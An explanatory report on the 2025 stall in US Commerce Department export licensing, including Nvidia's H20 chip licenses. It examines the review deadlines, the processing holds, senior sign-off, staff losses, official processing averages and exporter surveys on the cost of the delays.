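# The 2025 US export license backlog and the stalled chip licenses

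## How export licenses are decided, and what was reported stalled in August 2025

On August 1, 2025, Reuters reported that thousands of applications from US companies to export goods and technology were stalled at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that rules on them. They included Nvidia's applications to sell AI chips to China, and others for chipmaking equipment worth billions of dollars. The early version of the story, which Marine Link published as *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025), relies largely on anonymous sources.

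### What needs a license

An export license is government permission for a particular export, and most US exports don't need one. In fiscal 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023), companies shipped $8.5 billion of goods under BIS licenses, about 0.4% of all US exports, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. BIS regulates commercial items, some less sensitive military items, and "dual-use" items, which have mainly civilian uses but could also go into weapons or help a government abuse human rights. The State Department regulates the rest of the arms trade under its own rules.

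Whether an export needs a license depends on the item, the country, the buyer and the use. The exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled type of good a classification number, and checks that number against the destination. Even if the item and destination don't require a license, exports to anyone on the Entity List, a roster of foreign organizations that the government considers a security or foreign policy risk, generally do. The list had more than 2,600 entries in 92 countries at the end of fiscal 2023.

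In October 2022, BIS imposed controls on exports to China of certain advanced chips and the machines that make them. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the later changes. In 2023 BIS began to measure a chip's total processing performance and performance density, which extended the controls to chips that Nvidia had scaled down to fit under the first limits. In 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment. Some of that equipment needs a license for any destination in China, and some only for particular users or uses. Nvidia kept redesigning its chips to stay within the limits. Its H20, a version of the H100 with fewer cores, met the 2023 limits, but in the spring of 2025 BIS told the company that it needed a license for that chip too.

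The requirements have kept changing since then. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since November 19, 2026, extends the license requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting conditions. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that BIS never enforced.

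Each license requirement comes with a review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials reject an application unless the applicant gives them sufficient reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its facts. The policy can determine whether a whole product line can be exported. In January 2026, BIS moved certain AI chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with strict conditions, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

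### One application, ninety days

Suppose a company applies to ship an etching machine to a factory in China. Processing time is counted in calendar days from when BIS registers the application in its electronic system. BIS's *Part 750*, the section of the export regulations on processing, gives the bureau nine days for a first review. In that time BIS checks that the company has classified the machine correctly and asks for any missing documents. It can then approve the application, announce that it intends to deny it, return it because no license is needed, or refer it to other agencies with its own analysis.

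BIS would normally refer an application to export an etching machine to China to other agencies, chiefly the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Defense concentrates on national security and regional stability, and Energy on nuclear proliferation. State covers the widest range of concerns, from missile technology to terrorism and crime control. All three may review any application, though they can tell BIS that they do not need to see certain types. They have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. An agency that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the law behind them. If an agency sends no recommendation within 30 days, the regulation treats it as having no objection.

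If the agencies disagree, the application climbs a ladder of committees, and each rung has its own deadline:

| Step | Who decides or acts | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | Defense, State, Energy | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | The committee's chair | 14 | 53 |
| Time to appeal | Any agency that disagrees | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 69 |
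| Time to appeal | Head of a dissenting agency | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote | 11 | 85 |
| Time to appeal to the president | Head of a dissenting agency | 5 | 90 |

The steps add up to 90 days, which is also the overall limit for BIS to resolve every application or refer it to the president. The 90-day deadline therefore allows time for a dispute that reaches the White House. An application that everyone agrees on passes its last intermediate deadline by day 39.

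Such disputes are rare. In fiscal 2023 the Operating Committee, made up of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, reviewed 614 cases, and only 45 went on to the Advisory Committee, which works at the assistant secretary level. The Secretary of Commerce chairs the Review Board above that. The Operating Committee chair's 14-day limit may also be a little looser in practice than in the regulation, since BIS's web page *Operating Committee (OC)* describes the 14 days as an average.

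Some disputes have little to do with the merits of the export. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the reviews work. BIS processes applications in an unclassified computer system, while the other agencies use a classified one that belongs to Defense. BIS's reports on the reliability of foreign buyers are on a third, classified site, which few people at Defense and Energy can open. Officials at the reviewing agencies told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denial just to start the dispute process, because that was how they got the full file. They conceded that this wastes time. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to give the agencies easier access.

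The clock can stop, but only for listed reasons. The main ones are:

- BIS is waiting for the applicant to supply information, answer questions or accept conditions.
- The government is checking the buyer on the ground before deciding, provided that officials order the check and report on it promptly.
- Washington is seeking assurances from the buyer's government, or has to consult other governments under an agreement.
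- The law requires notice to Congress first, as with some exports to Iran, North Korea and Syria.

Two gaps in the rules mattered in 2025. First, nothing on the list covers an application that waits while BIS's own leadership settles its policy. Second, an agency that misses its 30-day deadline loses its say, but *Part 750* has no matching penalty for BIS, so an application that reaches day 91 without a decision stays pending. The deadlines come from Executive Order 12981, of 1995, which the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 codified, as the think tank CSIS notes in *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. They therefore have legal weight, but no mechanism enforces them for the applicant.

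BIS can approve an application, deny it, or return it "without action", for instance when the application has flaws that BIS cannot get corrected. If the company files again, the count restarts from zero. To deny an application, BIS first sends a letter stating its intention and reasons. The company has 20 days to respond, and unless BIS decides otherwise, the denial takes effect 45 days after the letter. The company then has another 45 days to appeal.

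### The fiscal 2023 baseline

When Reuters published its story, the latest official figures were for fiscal 2023. BIS processed 37,943 applications that year. It approved 85% of them, returned 13% without action and denied 2%. The average processing time was 38 days, including the time other agencies took.

The average had been lower in earlier years. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg gives 23 days for fiscal 2020 and 26 for fiscal 2021, when BIS handled more applications (41,446) than in 2023. The average rose to about 40 days in fiscal 2022.

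The overall average also combines very different kinds of applications. About half of those in fiscal 2023 concerned military parts, firearms and spacecraft, and the top destinations for the military parts included Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom. China cases took much longer. Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, told Congress that they averaged about 77 days in fiscal 2022, according to the South China Morning Post. A chip company applying to export to China in 2025 should therefore have expected a wait closer to eleven weeks than to the overall average of five and a half, even with the bureau working normally.

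The official average is also a poor warning of delays because it covers only applications that BIS has decided. An application that has been pending for ten months doesn't affect the average until BIS rules on it, so the published figure can stay low while the applications in the backlog get older.

### What Reuters reported, and on whose word

Two unnamed sources told Reuters that thousands of applications were "in limbo" because turmoil had left the bureau nearly paralyzed. Having thousands of applications open is normal for BIS. At 37,943 applications a year and 38 days each, roughly 3,950 are open on any given day (37,943 × 38 ÷ 365). The more serious claim is that the applications had stopped moving. Marine Link's text attributes this to the two sources and gives no figures on how old the applications were.

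One US official called the backlog the lengthiest in more than three decades, a period that begins before the current deadlines took effect in February 1996. This is one person's claim, reported without a figure, and "lengthiest" could refer to the number of applications or to the wait. Muhammad Zuhair, writing for the technology site Wccftech, changed the claim in *NVIDIA's H20 AI Export License Approval Reportedly Faces a Massive Backlog* by calling the backlog the "highest" in thirty years.

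The statement about Nvidia is firmer. Nvidia had announced on July 14 that the government had assured it of licenses for the H20, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials had confirmed that sales could go ahead. Unnamed sources told Reuters in the last days of July that BIS had not issued any of these licenses, with billions of dollars of orders at stake. That claim is specific, and later events fit it. RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported on August 9 in *Nvidia 'starting to get chip export licences to China'* (2025) that Commerce had begun to issue the licenses. Still, only 18 days had passed between Nvidia's announcement and the Reuters story. That is a short wait by BIS's usual standards, but it was odd because the officials in charge had already said what the decision would be.

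Two people spoke on the record about other exports. Sean Stein, president of the US-China Business Council, said companies in "whole sectors" saw no movement on licenses and no sign of when they might come. He included applications for chipmaking equipment worth billions of dollars. Stein represents companies that want those licenses, and his dollar figure is rough, but he was in a position to hear from many applicants.

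Jim Anzalone, who runs the Florida trade consultancy Compliance Assurance, described delays in licenses for sensors, radars and sonar going to Latin America and elsewhere, which suggests that the problem extended well beyond China and chips. He had also filed some two dozen applications months earlier to export chipmaking equipment to China, and had received scattered denials, four of them on the Wednesday before the story ran. These denials show that BIS was ruling on at least some applications for chipmaking equipment, which does not fit well with the account of whole sectors at a standstill.

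Reuters's sources also stressed that BIS was still approving some licenses, especially for exports to allied countries, and was still talking to some companies about their applications. Later retellings tend to leave this out. Those approvals could be a large share of the total, because much of the caseload consists of military parts for allies. Nobody outside the bureau could check, since BIS had published no count of pending applications and no processing time for 2025. A year later, the senior minority member of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) wrote to Commerce asking for information about reports that BIS had stopped issuing licenses on time.

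Even then, there was little dispute that licensing had slowed. Seven weeks before the Reuters story, a BIS official had acknowledged that applications were taking longer than usual, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still 'Discussing' Replacement for AI Diffusion, Seeing Lengthy Licensing Times* (2025). But explanations for the slowdown differed. Reuters's sources blamed management and the loss of experienced staff. Commerce did not respond in time for the early version of the story, but Zuhair relays its explanation that the backlog came from checking applications strictly to protect national security, when others would have had the bureau "rubber-stamping" them.

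## Why applications stopped moving

A stalled application may be waiting for a licensing officer to start work on it, or it may have every agency's recommendation and need only a signature. The explanations for the 2025 backlog apply to different stages of the process, so knowing where an application stopped helps identify the cause.

### The holds of February and March 2025

The slowdown began when BIS told licensing officers to "hold without action" all new applications filed after February 5, 2025, according to Buchanan's alert *Department of Commerce Pauses Processing of All New Export License Applications*. The law firm's attorneys had contacted the bureau, where licensing officers confirmed the instruction. An official added that some urgent applications might still get through.

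Exporters can see the status "Hold without action" in STELA, the online portal for tracking applications. BIS keeps the application on file, but nobody processes it until the hold ends. A new application stops during BIS's first review, before Defense, State or Energy has seen it, so the 30-day period for those agencies to respond does not start. BIS had used the status before, during a pause on firearms licenses described in Thompson Hine's *BIS Halts New Licenses for Firearm Exports* (2023). BIS announced that pause, limited it to four classification numbers and exempted government buyers. The 2025 hold was unannounced and covered every kind of product.

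James Rockas, BIS's acting head for most of February, was the official behind the pause. President Trump had ordered Commerce and State on his first day in office to look for loopholes in the export control system, and BIS staff told companies that licenses were on hold because of a policy review. Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* cites three people familiar with the matter, who said that Rockas led the review and asked to examine many of the applications himself, though he seemed to have little export control expertise. He had come from a conservative advocacy group and had contributed to Project 2025, a policy blueprint that called for much tighter controls on China.

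Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* quotes a milder account that the Semiconductor Industry Association gave its members. The association's sources said there was no "formal hold". They said Rockas had asked to review licenses "to ensure policy alignment", which caused delays, and that officers mindful of their deadlines had put some files on hold in the meantime. The two accounts differ on who gave the order, but in both, applications stopped because the acting head wanted to review them first. The hold would not have helped officers meet their deadlines, because a policy review is not one of the grounds for pausing them.

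The first pause was short. Shooting News Weekly's *Commerce Department Has Ended Biden Administration's Ban on Small Arms Exports* (2025) reproduces a February 22 post in which a firearms trade group's representative wrote that BIS had told the group the day before that the pause was over. Export Compliance Daily checked STELA and found that some of the held applications had since gone to other agencies, and that BIS had approved one license, with conditions, on February 25. Several industry lawyers believed that BIS was still holding the more sensitive applications, such as those for advanced technology going to China. Even a complete restart would have left a backlog, because 16 days of new applications come to nearly 1,700 at fiscal 2023's volume.

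Jeffrey Kessler, a Washington trade lawyer, took over as under secretary in March, and late that month BIS stopped processing applications again. Days earlier, officials at the bureau's annual conference had said that licensing should soon return to normal. Four people confirmed the second pause for an April report that Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Developments* summarizes. Export Compliance Daily's *Project 2025 Contributor No Longer With BIS as Deputy Undersecretary* (2025) attributes it to Kessler. By the end of April, it was unclear whether the pause was still in force, though BIS had approved some licenses for close allies.

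In June, Tim Mooney, who ran the regulatory policy division at BIS, told an industry advisory committee that a new administration naturally looks at licenses, and that applications were moving even if some took "a little bit longer", Export Compliance Daily reported. One committee member replied that they had not seen a license since January. Katherine Moy, a trade lawyer at Microsoft, said that over six months the process had "basically ground to a halt". Both spoke only for their own companies, but their accounts suggest longer delays than Mooney described.

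### Sign-off at the top

The main evidence about Kessler's role comes from a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than 20 unnamed sources. Bloomberg Government published it as *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), and Transport Topics ran a syndicated copy as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Several sources said that since 2025 Kessler has insisted on the power to review and veto nearly every license, and that he now has a computer system for doing so. His predecessors rarely weighed in on individual applications. Under the regulations, the under secretary decides license appeals and has no other defined role in licensing.

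A veto of this kind would come after the officer has finished with an application and the agencies have agreed on it. The practice may predate Kessler. In February 2025 a former senior export control official wrote to members of the Senate Banking Committee that BIS staff were printing out applications on which the agencies had already reached consensus and giving them to the acting under secretary "to personally decide". The official called this a direct violation of the Export Control Reform Act. That is debatable, because the rules give the under secretary no role in ordinary cases but don't necessarily forbid one. The 90-day limit still applies, no matter how many people review an application.

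A bottleneck is plausible given the volume of applications. BIS decided about 30,500 in 2025, or roughly 120 per working day. Spending three minutes on each would take one person six hours a day. Kessler may well let most of them pass at a glance, and the sources say that he is able to review licenses, not that he reads them all. Several people said that when companies complain about delays, he tells them to call him to get a license approved. He may simply be responsive, but this also suggests that some licenses were waiting only for him.

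Some of the same people said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demands the final word and has held up chip licenses and even staff travel. A person familiar with the bureau's operations, also unnamed, told Bloomberg that the account of Lutnick's involvement was false. The same person rejected an account of a February 2026 staff meeting at which Kessler reportedly drew groans by insisting that there was no licensing pause. The person conceded that the administration had exercised closer control in general, but denied that this had caused a backlog.

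Kessler also restricted contact with companies. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek ‘Massive’ Increase in China Penalties* (2025) describes a recording of a staff meeting on March 27, 2025, in which he said that communication outside the bureau should be "very cabined-in". He made an exception for companies' own pending applications. Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Preparing for Tighter China Restrictions, Penalties as Questions Surround BIS Policy* reports that some compliance officers struggled to get updates from their usual contacts, while several lawyers had no trouble. BIS reports that its exporter services office answered 35,516 calls and emails in fiscal 2025, 4,755 more than the year before. Yet in a CSIS survey in early 2026, several companies said they had hired law firms to get information that BIS used to share routinely.

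Silence mostly keeps exporters from learning why an application has stalled or fixing a problem early, but it doesn't stop the application by itself. Restricting staff's attendance at meetings with other agencies could do more damage, because agencies settle contested applications in such meetings and a file could get stuck there. Two of Reuters's sources said it had been "tricky" for staff to get approval from Kessler's office to attend, according to Marine Link. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, asked Commerce in July 2026 whether the dispute committees were still meeting regularly.

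### Fewer people to do the work

Several staffing figures are in circulation, and they are easy to mix up because most of them are close to 20%.

| Group | Reported loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Commerce Department | Roughly 20% of staff | Federal workforce report cited in Warren's letter |
| BIS | 101 employees, or 19%, since 2024 | Office of Personnel Management |
| Export Administration, within BIS | Nearly a fifth of 218 employees | Bloomberg's review of LinkedIn profiles and the bureau's website, plus interviews |
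| Licensing officers | At least 15 people | Unnamed people familiar with the departures |

The Commerce-wide figure is a poor guide to licensing because the department also employs many people whose work has nothing to do with exports. The Export Administration figure matters most because that unit handles the applications. A fifth of 218 is about 40 people, but Bloomberg counted departures without subtracting any replacements.

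Staff losses like these slow BIS's first review of an application, because that review depends on technical knowledge and many of those who left had a lot of it. According to Transport Topics, 10 of the 12 most senior posts in Export Administration have changed hands since the start of 2025. The bureau also lost the director responsible for semiconductor licensing. Two former officials said early in 2025 that BIS was already "one employee deep" in many technology areas, so a single resignation could leave a category of goods without an expert.

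The unit had been short-staffed for years. It gained one position over the period that GAO examined in its June 2025 report, while the enforcement side of BIS gained 76, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). Meanwhile, the chip controls had brought in a surge of complicated applications.

Export Administration also had no permanent head. Trump chose Landon Heid, a former congressional staffer who favored a hard line on China, in February 2025, then withdrew the nomination in the second half of the year, as Freifeld reported for Reuters. The unit still had only an acting leader in April 2026. The permanent head, an assistant secretary, would normally run licensing day to day and could have made some of the decisions that went to Kessler, though no source ties particular delays to the vacancy.

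Ron Kirk, a lawyer who was US trade representative under President Obama, said in August 2025 that getting licenses had become "almost stagnant" and blamed staff cuts. Export Compliance Daily's *US Export Licensing Has 'Almost Become Stagnant,' Former Official Says* (2025) quotes him as passing on "what we're also hearing", so his account is secondhand. The person who defended BIS to Bloomberg said that many of those who left were disgruntled and didn't want to change how they worked. But Kessler has agreed that the bureau needs more people. In March 2025 he told staff that its size was not "commensurate with the importance of the issues" it handles. *Export Controls Are Entering a New Era* (Torres, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 he asked Congress for money to hire engineers and technical experts for more complex reviews.

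### Unsettled policy and competing work

An officer can't easily recommend a decision when the policy behind it is about to change. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would drop and replace the AI Diffusion Rule. A month later, according to Mooney, officials were still discussing what should come next. Mooney also acknowledged delays in advisory opinions, BIS's written answers on how the rules apply to a transaction. He said those on advanced computing were slow partly because they touched on policy. An application to export the same chips raises the same questions, though Mooney was not talking about licenses.

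US export policy toward China tightened and then loosened in mid-2025. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports, With More to Come, Sources Say* (2025) cites two people who said that in late May BIS was suspending and revoking licenses it had already granted for chip-design software and civil aviation items. By mid-July officials were promising Nvidia its H20 licenses. Senior officials could use a China license as a concession in the trade negotiations then under way, which gave them a reason to leave finished applications unsigned. No source documents this for a particular license, but the fate of the Affiliates Rule shows how closely export controls and trade talks had become linked.

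BIS published that rule on September 30, 2025. It extended license requirements to foreign companies at least 50% owned by one or more companies on certain restricted lists, including the Entity List. Days later, China announced sweeping limits on exports of rare earth magnets, citing the rule as part of its justification. In November, after Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a truce, BIS suspended the rule for a year. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) describes this as the use of export controls as a "diplomatic bargaining chip". BIS has since extended the suspension through January 10, 2027 (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

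People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that career staff had warned Kessler the rule would be hard to implement. The person familiar with BIS's operations disputed this. The rule accounts for little of the backlog. It took effect two months after the Reuters story, and although it covered tens of thousands of additional companies, BIS expected it to produce few applications. Visual Compliance's *U.S. Pauses BIS 50% Affiliates Rule for One Year* reports the bureau's estimate that suspending the rule would reduce applications by about 245. Drafting the rule took some staff time before August, but no source gives an amount.

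Tariffs also added to the bureau's work. BIS runs the investigations under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which allows tariffs on national security grounds, and says it has launched more of them than under any earlier administration. They cover products including steel, cars, timber, drugs and chips. Because a specific BIS unit administers the program, the investigations probably drew Kessler's attention away from licensing more than they took up licensing officers' time.

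The 43-day government shutdown is a good explanation for delays in the fall of 2025, but it began on October 1 and so cannot explain earlier ones. Thompson Hine's *Status of Trade-Related Agency Operations During Government Shutdown* (2025) reports that the shutdown significantly curtailed export licensing. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) lists it with staff turnover as a reason for slower processing, which is fair for the period as a whole, though the shutdown did not cause the delays in August.

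### The government's case

The administration's main defense is still Commerce's early explanation that it was deliberately checking exports more strictly. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Kessler (2026) said that before Trump's return BIS had "rubber-stamped" licenses, even for sensitive technologies and companies on the Entity List. White House spokesman Kush Desai called the new approach "nimble and hands-on".

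According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for exports to companies on the Entity List, most of them for the Chinese companies SMIC and Huawei. In the last three quarters of 2025, BIS granted 16 new ones, and only in unusual situations such as winding down operations in sanctioned countries. Spread evenly over four years, 2,100 licenses would be about 390 in three quarters.

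Nazak Nikakhtar, who carried out the under secretary's duties in Trump's first term, defends both Kessler's aims and his method. She praised him for replacing country-wide caps on chip exports with strict, confidential conditions negotiated case by case, as in the agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Such decisions take more of senior officials' time, and an administration could reasonably accept slower licensing to get these conditions.

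This is a good defense of delay on sensitive China cases but a weaker defense of the backlog as a whole. Licenses for Entity List companies averaged about 525 a year under Biden, while BIS approved some 32,000 applications of all kinds in fiscal 2023, so the change affects less than 2% of approvals. A stricter policy should also produce denials, which remove applications from the queue. The February hold stopped new applications regardless of sensitivity.

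The government also disputes that output fell because of how it runs the bureau. Two people familiar with the data told Bloomberg that BIS processed about 25% fewer licenses in 2025. The person who defended the bureau attributed the drop partly to the shutdown and partly to a 15% fall in applications. The shutdown took up about 12% of the year. If BIS had decided no applications during that time, the two factors together would account for almost the entire drop.

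The shutdown and a fall in applications can't account for the delays in August. The shutdown had not happened yet, and fewer applications should have made the queue easier to clear. BIS also says that its average processing time in 2025 was 62 days, close to the 60 days of 2024 and well inside the 90-day limit, but that average, like the earlier ones, excludes pending applications.

### Which cause fits which files

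Staff losses do not explain well why applications sat unsigned after clearing agency review, because the officers had already done their part. The need for sign-off at the top explains these delays much better. The former official's letter described this situation in February 2025, and exporters who answered the CSIS survey a year later reported China cases held at final approval. Unsettled policy is also a plausible explanation, but for China it is hard to separate from the need for sign-off, since the same few people controlled both. A finished chip license might wait because Kessler had not looked at it, or because he had looked and the answer depended on the trade talks. If a finished license for a routine sale to an ally sat unsigned, the bottleneck was probably sign-off at the top.

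The holds and the staff departures are the possible reasons why some applications never reached an officer or sat untouched once they did. The two would have different effects. A hold appears as a status in STELA, starts on a particular date and ends when someone lifts it. A shortage of officers slows all applications a little, causes the worst delays where the experts have left, and continues to slow applications after the hold is lifted.

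The order of events suggests that the holds started the backlog. Officers stopped work on new applications on February 5, before Kessler arrived and before most of the reported departures. The holds also have the strongest evidence, including STELA entries and officers' statements to lawyers. Bloomberg also examined a photographed copy of one officer's operating procedures, which showed the pause in effect in March. The reasons the backlog lasted until August are less certain. Staff losses and top-level review probably worsened each other's effects, because the under secretary needed more officers to answer him as he questioned more applications, and he had fewer.

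## How long the delays were and what they cost

BIS gives an average wait of 62 days for exporters in 2025, the chip industry's trade association found 76, and more than half the companies in one survey put their own average above 180. These figures cover different applications, so all three could be accurate.

### The official averages

Critics usually compare the 62-day average with the 38 days of fiscal 2023, as Warren did in her Senate Banking Committee letter, where she called the change "a stark increase". The Bureau of Industry and Security puts the 2024 average at 60 days. If that is right, 22 of the 24 extra days came before Trump returned to office, so the holds and staff losses of 2025 can't explain them.

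The 2024 figure is hard to check because it appears only as a comparison in the fiscal 2025 report. The officials who wrote that report had an interest in making the previous year look slow. In July 2026 Warren was still asking for the separate 2024 report that the law requires.

Reviews of China applications were already getting slower, though. In *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, her Senate testimony as head of Export Administration under Biden, Kendler (2024) reported that these applications took 92 days on average in calendar 2023, up from 76 in 2021. All other applications took 31 days. China made up about 11% of the total, so the overall average was the familiar 38 days.

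A change in the mix of applications explains a little of the later increase. In April 2024 BIS dropped most of its remaining license requirements for Australia and the United Kingdom. Applications for the two countries in early 2025 were down about 50% from a year earlier, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing Impact of Reduced Licensing Requirements for Australia, UK, Official Says* (2025). BIS tends to process applications for close allies quickly, so having fewer of them raises the average processing time even if staff work at the same speed.

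This effect can explain only part of the increase. BIS decided about 7,400 fewer applications in 2025 than in fiscal 2023. Even if all the missing applications had taken no time, removing them would have raised the fiscal 2023 average only to 47 days, far below the 62 days in 2025. The rest of the increase must come from slower processing or harder applications.

The 76-day average comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which collected data from members including Intel, AMD and ASML. According to Transport Topics, it covers licenses in the first half of 2025 for older chips and for advanced chips going to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. The best official comparison for the allied exports is the 31 days that non-China applications took in 2023, so their wait may have more than doubled.

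A person familiar with BIS's operations objected that chips going to allied countries need a license only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. If so, the association's data cover unusually sensitive exports, whose licenses would have taken longer than 31 days in 2023 too.

### What an average of decided cases leaves out

Leaving out pending applications can change the average a great deal. Take a hypothetical group of 100. BIS decides 80 of them in 40 days each, and the other 20 are still waiting after 200 days. The published average is 40 days. If the waiting applications count at their current age, the average is 72 days:

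(80 × 40 + 20 × 200) ÷ 100 = 72

Even 72 is too low, because the 20 applications have not finished waiting.

The published average can also rise when BIS clears a backlog. If BIS cleared those 20 old applications the next day, its average would jump from 40 days to 72. Setting difficult applications aside lowers the average while the backlog grows. The small rise from 60 days to 62 is therefore weak evidence that licensing ran normally in 2025. It is also weak evidence of a new slowdown, since applications that officers held in February and March and decided later in the year may have raised the average.

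A House bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in April 2026 would require a breakdown of applications by status, including "on hold without action", and the median processing time as well as the average. According to Congress.wiki's *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026), BIS would also have to report every quarter and give an explanation to any applicant who had waited 120 days. The breakdown by status would help most, since a median of decided applications would still leave out the pending ones.

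### How many applications were waiting

Multiplying the number of applications handled per day by the average days each one takes gives about 3,950 open applications for fiscal 2023. The same calculation for 2025, with about 84 applications a day and 62 days each, gives about 5,200. These are estimates, not BIS figures, and they hold only if applications arrive and leave at the same steady rate.

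The age of the applications matters much more than their number. Five thousand pending applications are a normal workload if they are a month old, but mean the system has broken down if they are a year old.

BIS probably did not keep up with license applications in 2025. Its volume had been stable for years. Licensing officers decided 189,814 applications from fiscal 2018 through 2022, or about 38,000 a year, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024). In 2025 they decided a fifth fewer than that average.

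Decisions reportedly fell by about 25% from 2024 and applications by only about 15%, which also implies a growing queue. If BIS received and decided 100 applications in 2024, it would have received 85 and decided 75 in 2025, adding 10 to the queue. Scaled up to 30,500 decisions, that is about 4,000 additional pending applications by the end of the year. The inputs are round numbers from unnamed people, so this is only a rough estimate. The shutdown may account for much of the shortfall in decisions, but applicants still had to wait. Warren asked BIS how many applications it had received and processed, and the answers would allow a more reliable estimate.

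### What exporters said about their waits

Two surveys collected information directly from exporters. Three technology trade associations distributed the CSIS survey to their members. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, conducted a flash survey. Zheng reports its results in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*.

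| | CSIS | Zheng, US-China Business Council |
|---|---|---|
| Date | January to March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Responses | 31 | 31 |
| Respondents | Two-thirds chip companies, nearly all large | Mainly technology, industrial, energy and healthcare companies |
| Waiting time | 56% had average reviews of over 180 days | 66% had licenses pending at least three months, 31% for one to two years |
| Cost | 54% lost business or contracts | 36% lost at least tens of millions of dollars |

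Companies with bad experiences are more likely to answer surveys like these, as CSIS warns, and the groups that reached them want faster licensing, though the trade associations did not fund or design the CSIS survey. The samples are also small. CSIS's percentages for waiting times fit 27 answers, which would make the 56% 15 companies. Six companies, or 22%, said their reviews averaged 90 days or less, while nine gave averages between 300 and 390 days.

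CSIS found a median of 210 days among 20 companies that named China as a primary market, and 135 days among seven that did not. The 210-day figure is compatible with the official average of 62 days. If China still made up 11% of applications and those took 210 days, the rest would need to average about 44 days. The 135-day figure comes from seven companies, probably with difficult products, and cannot be typical of exports to the rest of the world, because the overall average would then be far higher.

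Both medians are based on the average each company reported to CSIS, so a company with two applications counts as much as one with 500. Exporters to China also sell elsewhere, and the survey did not separate their applications by destination.

The US-China Business Council's percentages are also shares of companies rather than applications, so a company that received a hundred prompt approvals but had one application stuck for 14 months could be among the 31%. Three months is also a weak test of delay for exports to China, because those applications averaged 92 days in 2023. Most of the council's respondents (56%) said that comparable licenses used to take one to three months. Waits of one to two years are far outside that range and are the stronger evidence that something had gone wrong.

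### What the waiting cost

CSIS lists "billions of dollars" in affected exports among its main findings, but that total depends heavily on one company, which reported $6.5 billion. Of the companies that gave a figure, 76% had more than $10 million in exports delayed and 24% had more than $50 million. Those percentages are consistent with 17 companies giving figures, four of them above $50 million. The other three above $50 million appear to be the companies that reported $100 million, $160 million and $600 million.

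CSIS calls the last figure an extreme outlier that may cover a whole product line. For comparison, all US exports under BIS licenses totaled $8.5 billion in fiscal 2023. An AI chip maker could still have that much in delayed exports, since some chips that now need a license for China did not need one then. Without the outlier, the companies' delayed exports total between $1 billion and $1.4 billion.

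A delayed export may still go ahead later, so these sums aren't losses. The 54% of companies that lost business or contracts are better evidence of lasting harm, though CSIS has no total for what they lost. In the council's survey, several companies put their losses in the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Zheng does not say how many companies answered the questions on losses. The percentages fit either 11 or 22 respondents, so the 36% that lost at least tens of millions could be as few as four companies.

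Companies also reported harm beyond canceled orders. In the CSIS survey, 62% said delays had damaged relationships with existing customers, and some of those customers were looking for suppliers that don't need US licenses. A fifth of the companies were restructuring their business to avoid products under certain control numbers. Delays also affect hiring, because a company needs a "deemed export" license to share some controlled technology with foreign employees inside the United States. About a third of the council's respondents reported delays with these licenses, and some said the delays made it hard to recruit and to staff research projects.

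### One equipment maker's backlog

On August 14, 2025, two weeks after the Reuters story, the chipmaking equipment company Applied Materials gave investors a weak forecast. In its *Q3 Fiscal 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), chief executive Gary Dickerson named a "large backlog of pending export license applications" as one of three reasons. The company assumed it would receive none of its pending licenses in the next quarter. This was an on-the-record account of a backlog that Reuters had described mostly through anonymous sources, though licensing delays are also a convenient excuse for a poor forecast.

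The cost of the backlog is much harder to estimate. Applied Materials expected its revenue to fall from $7.3 billion to $6.7 billion and China's share of it to fall from 35% to 29%, or about $600 million less from China. Chief financial officer Brice Hill attributed the decline mainly to Chinese customers still absorbing equipment they had bought in 2023 and 2024.

When an analyst asked how much revenue the licenses represented, Hill declined to give an amount, according to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* (2025), but said there were many of them and the backlog had been growing for several quarters. He also said approvals would not raise sales right away, because Applied would need time to plan and build the machines. An approval in August would have helped sales in later quarters, so the $600 million does not measure what the delays cost.

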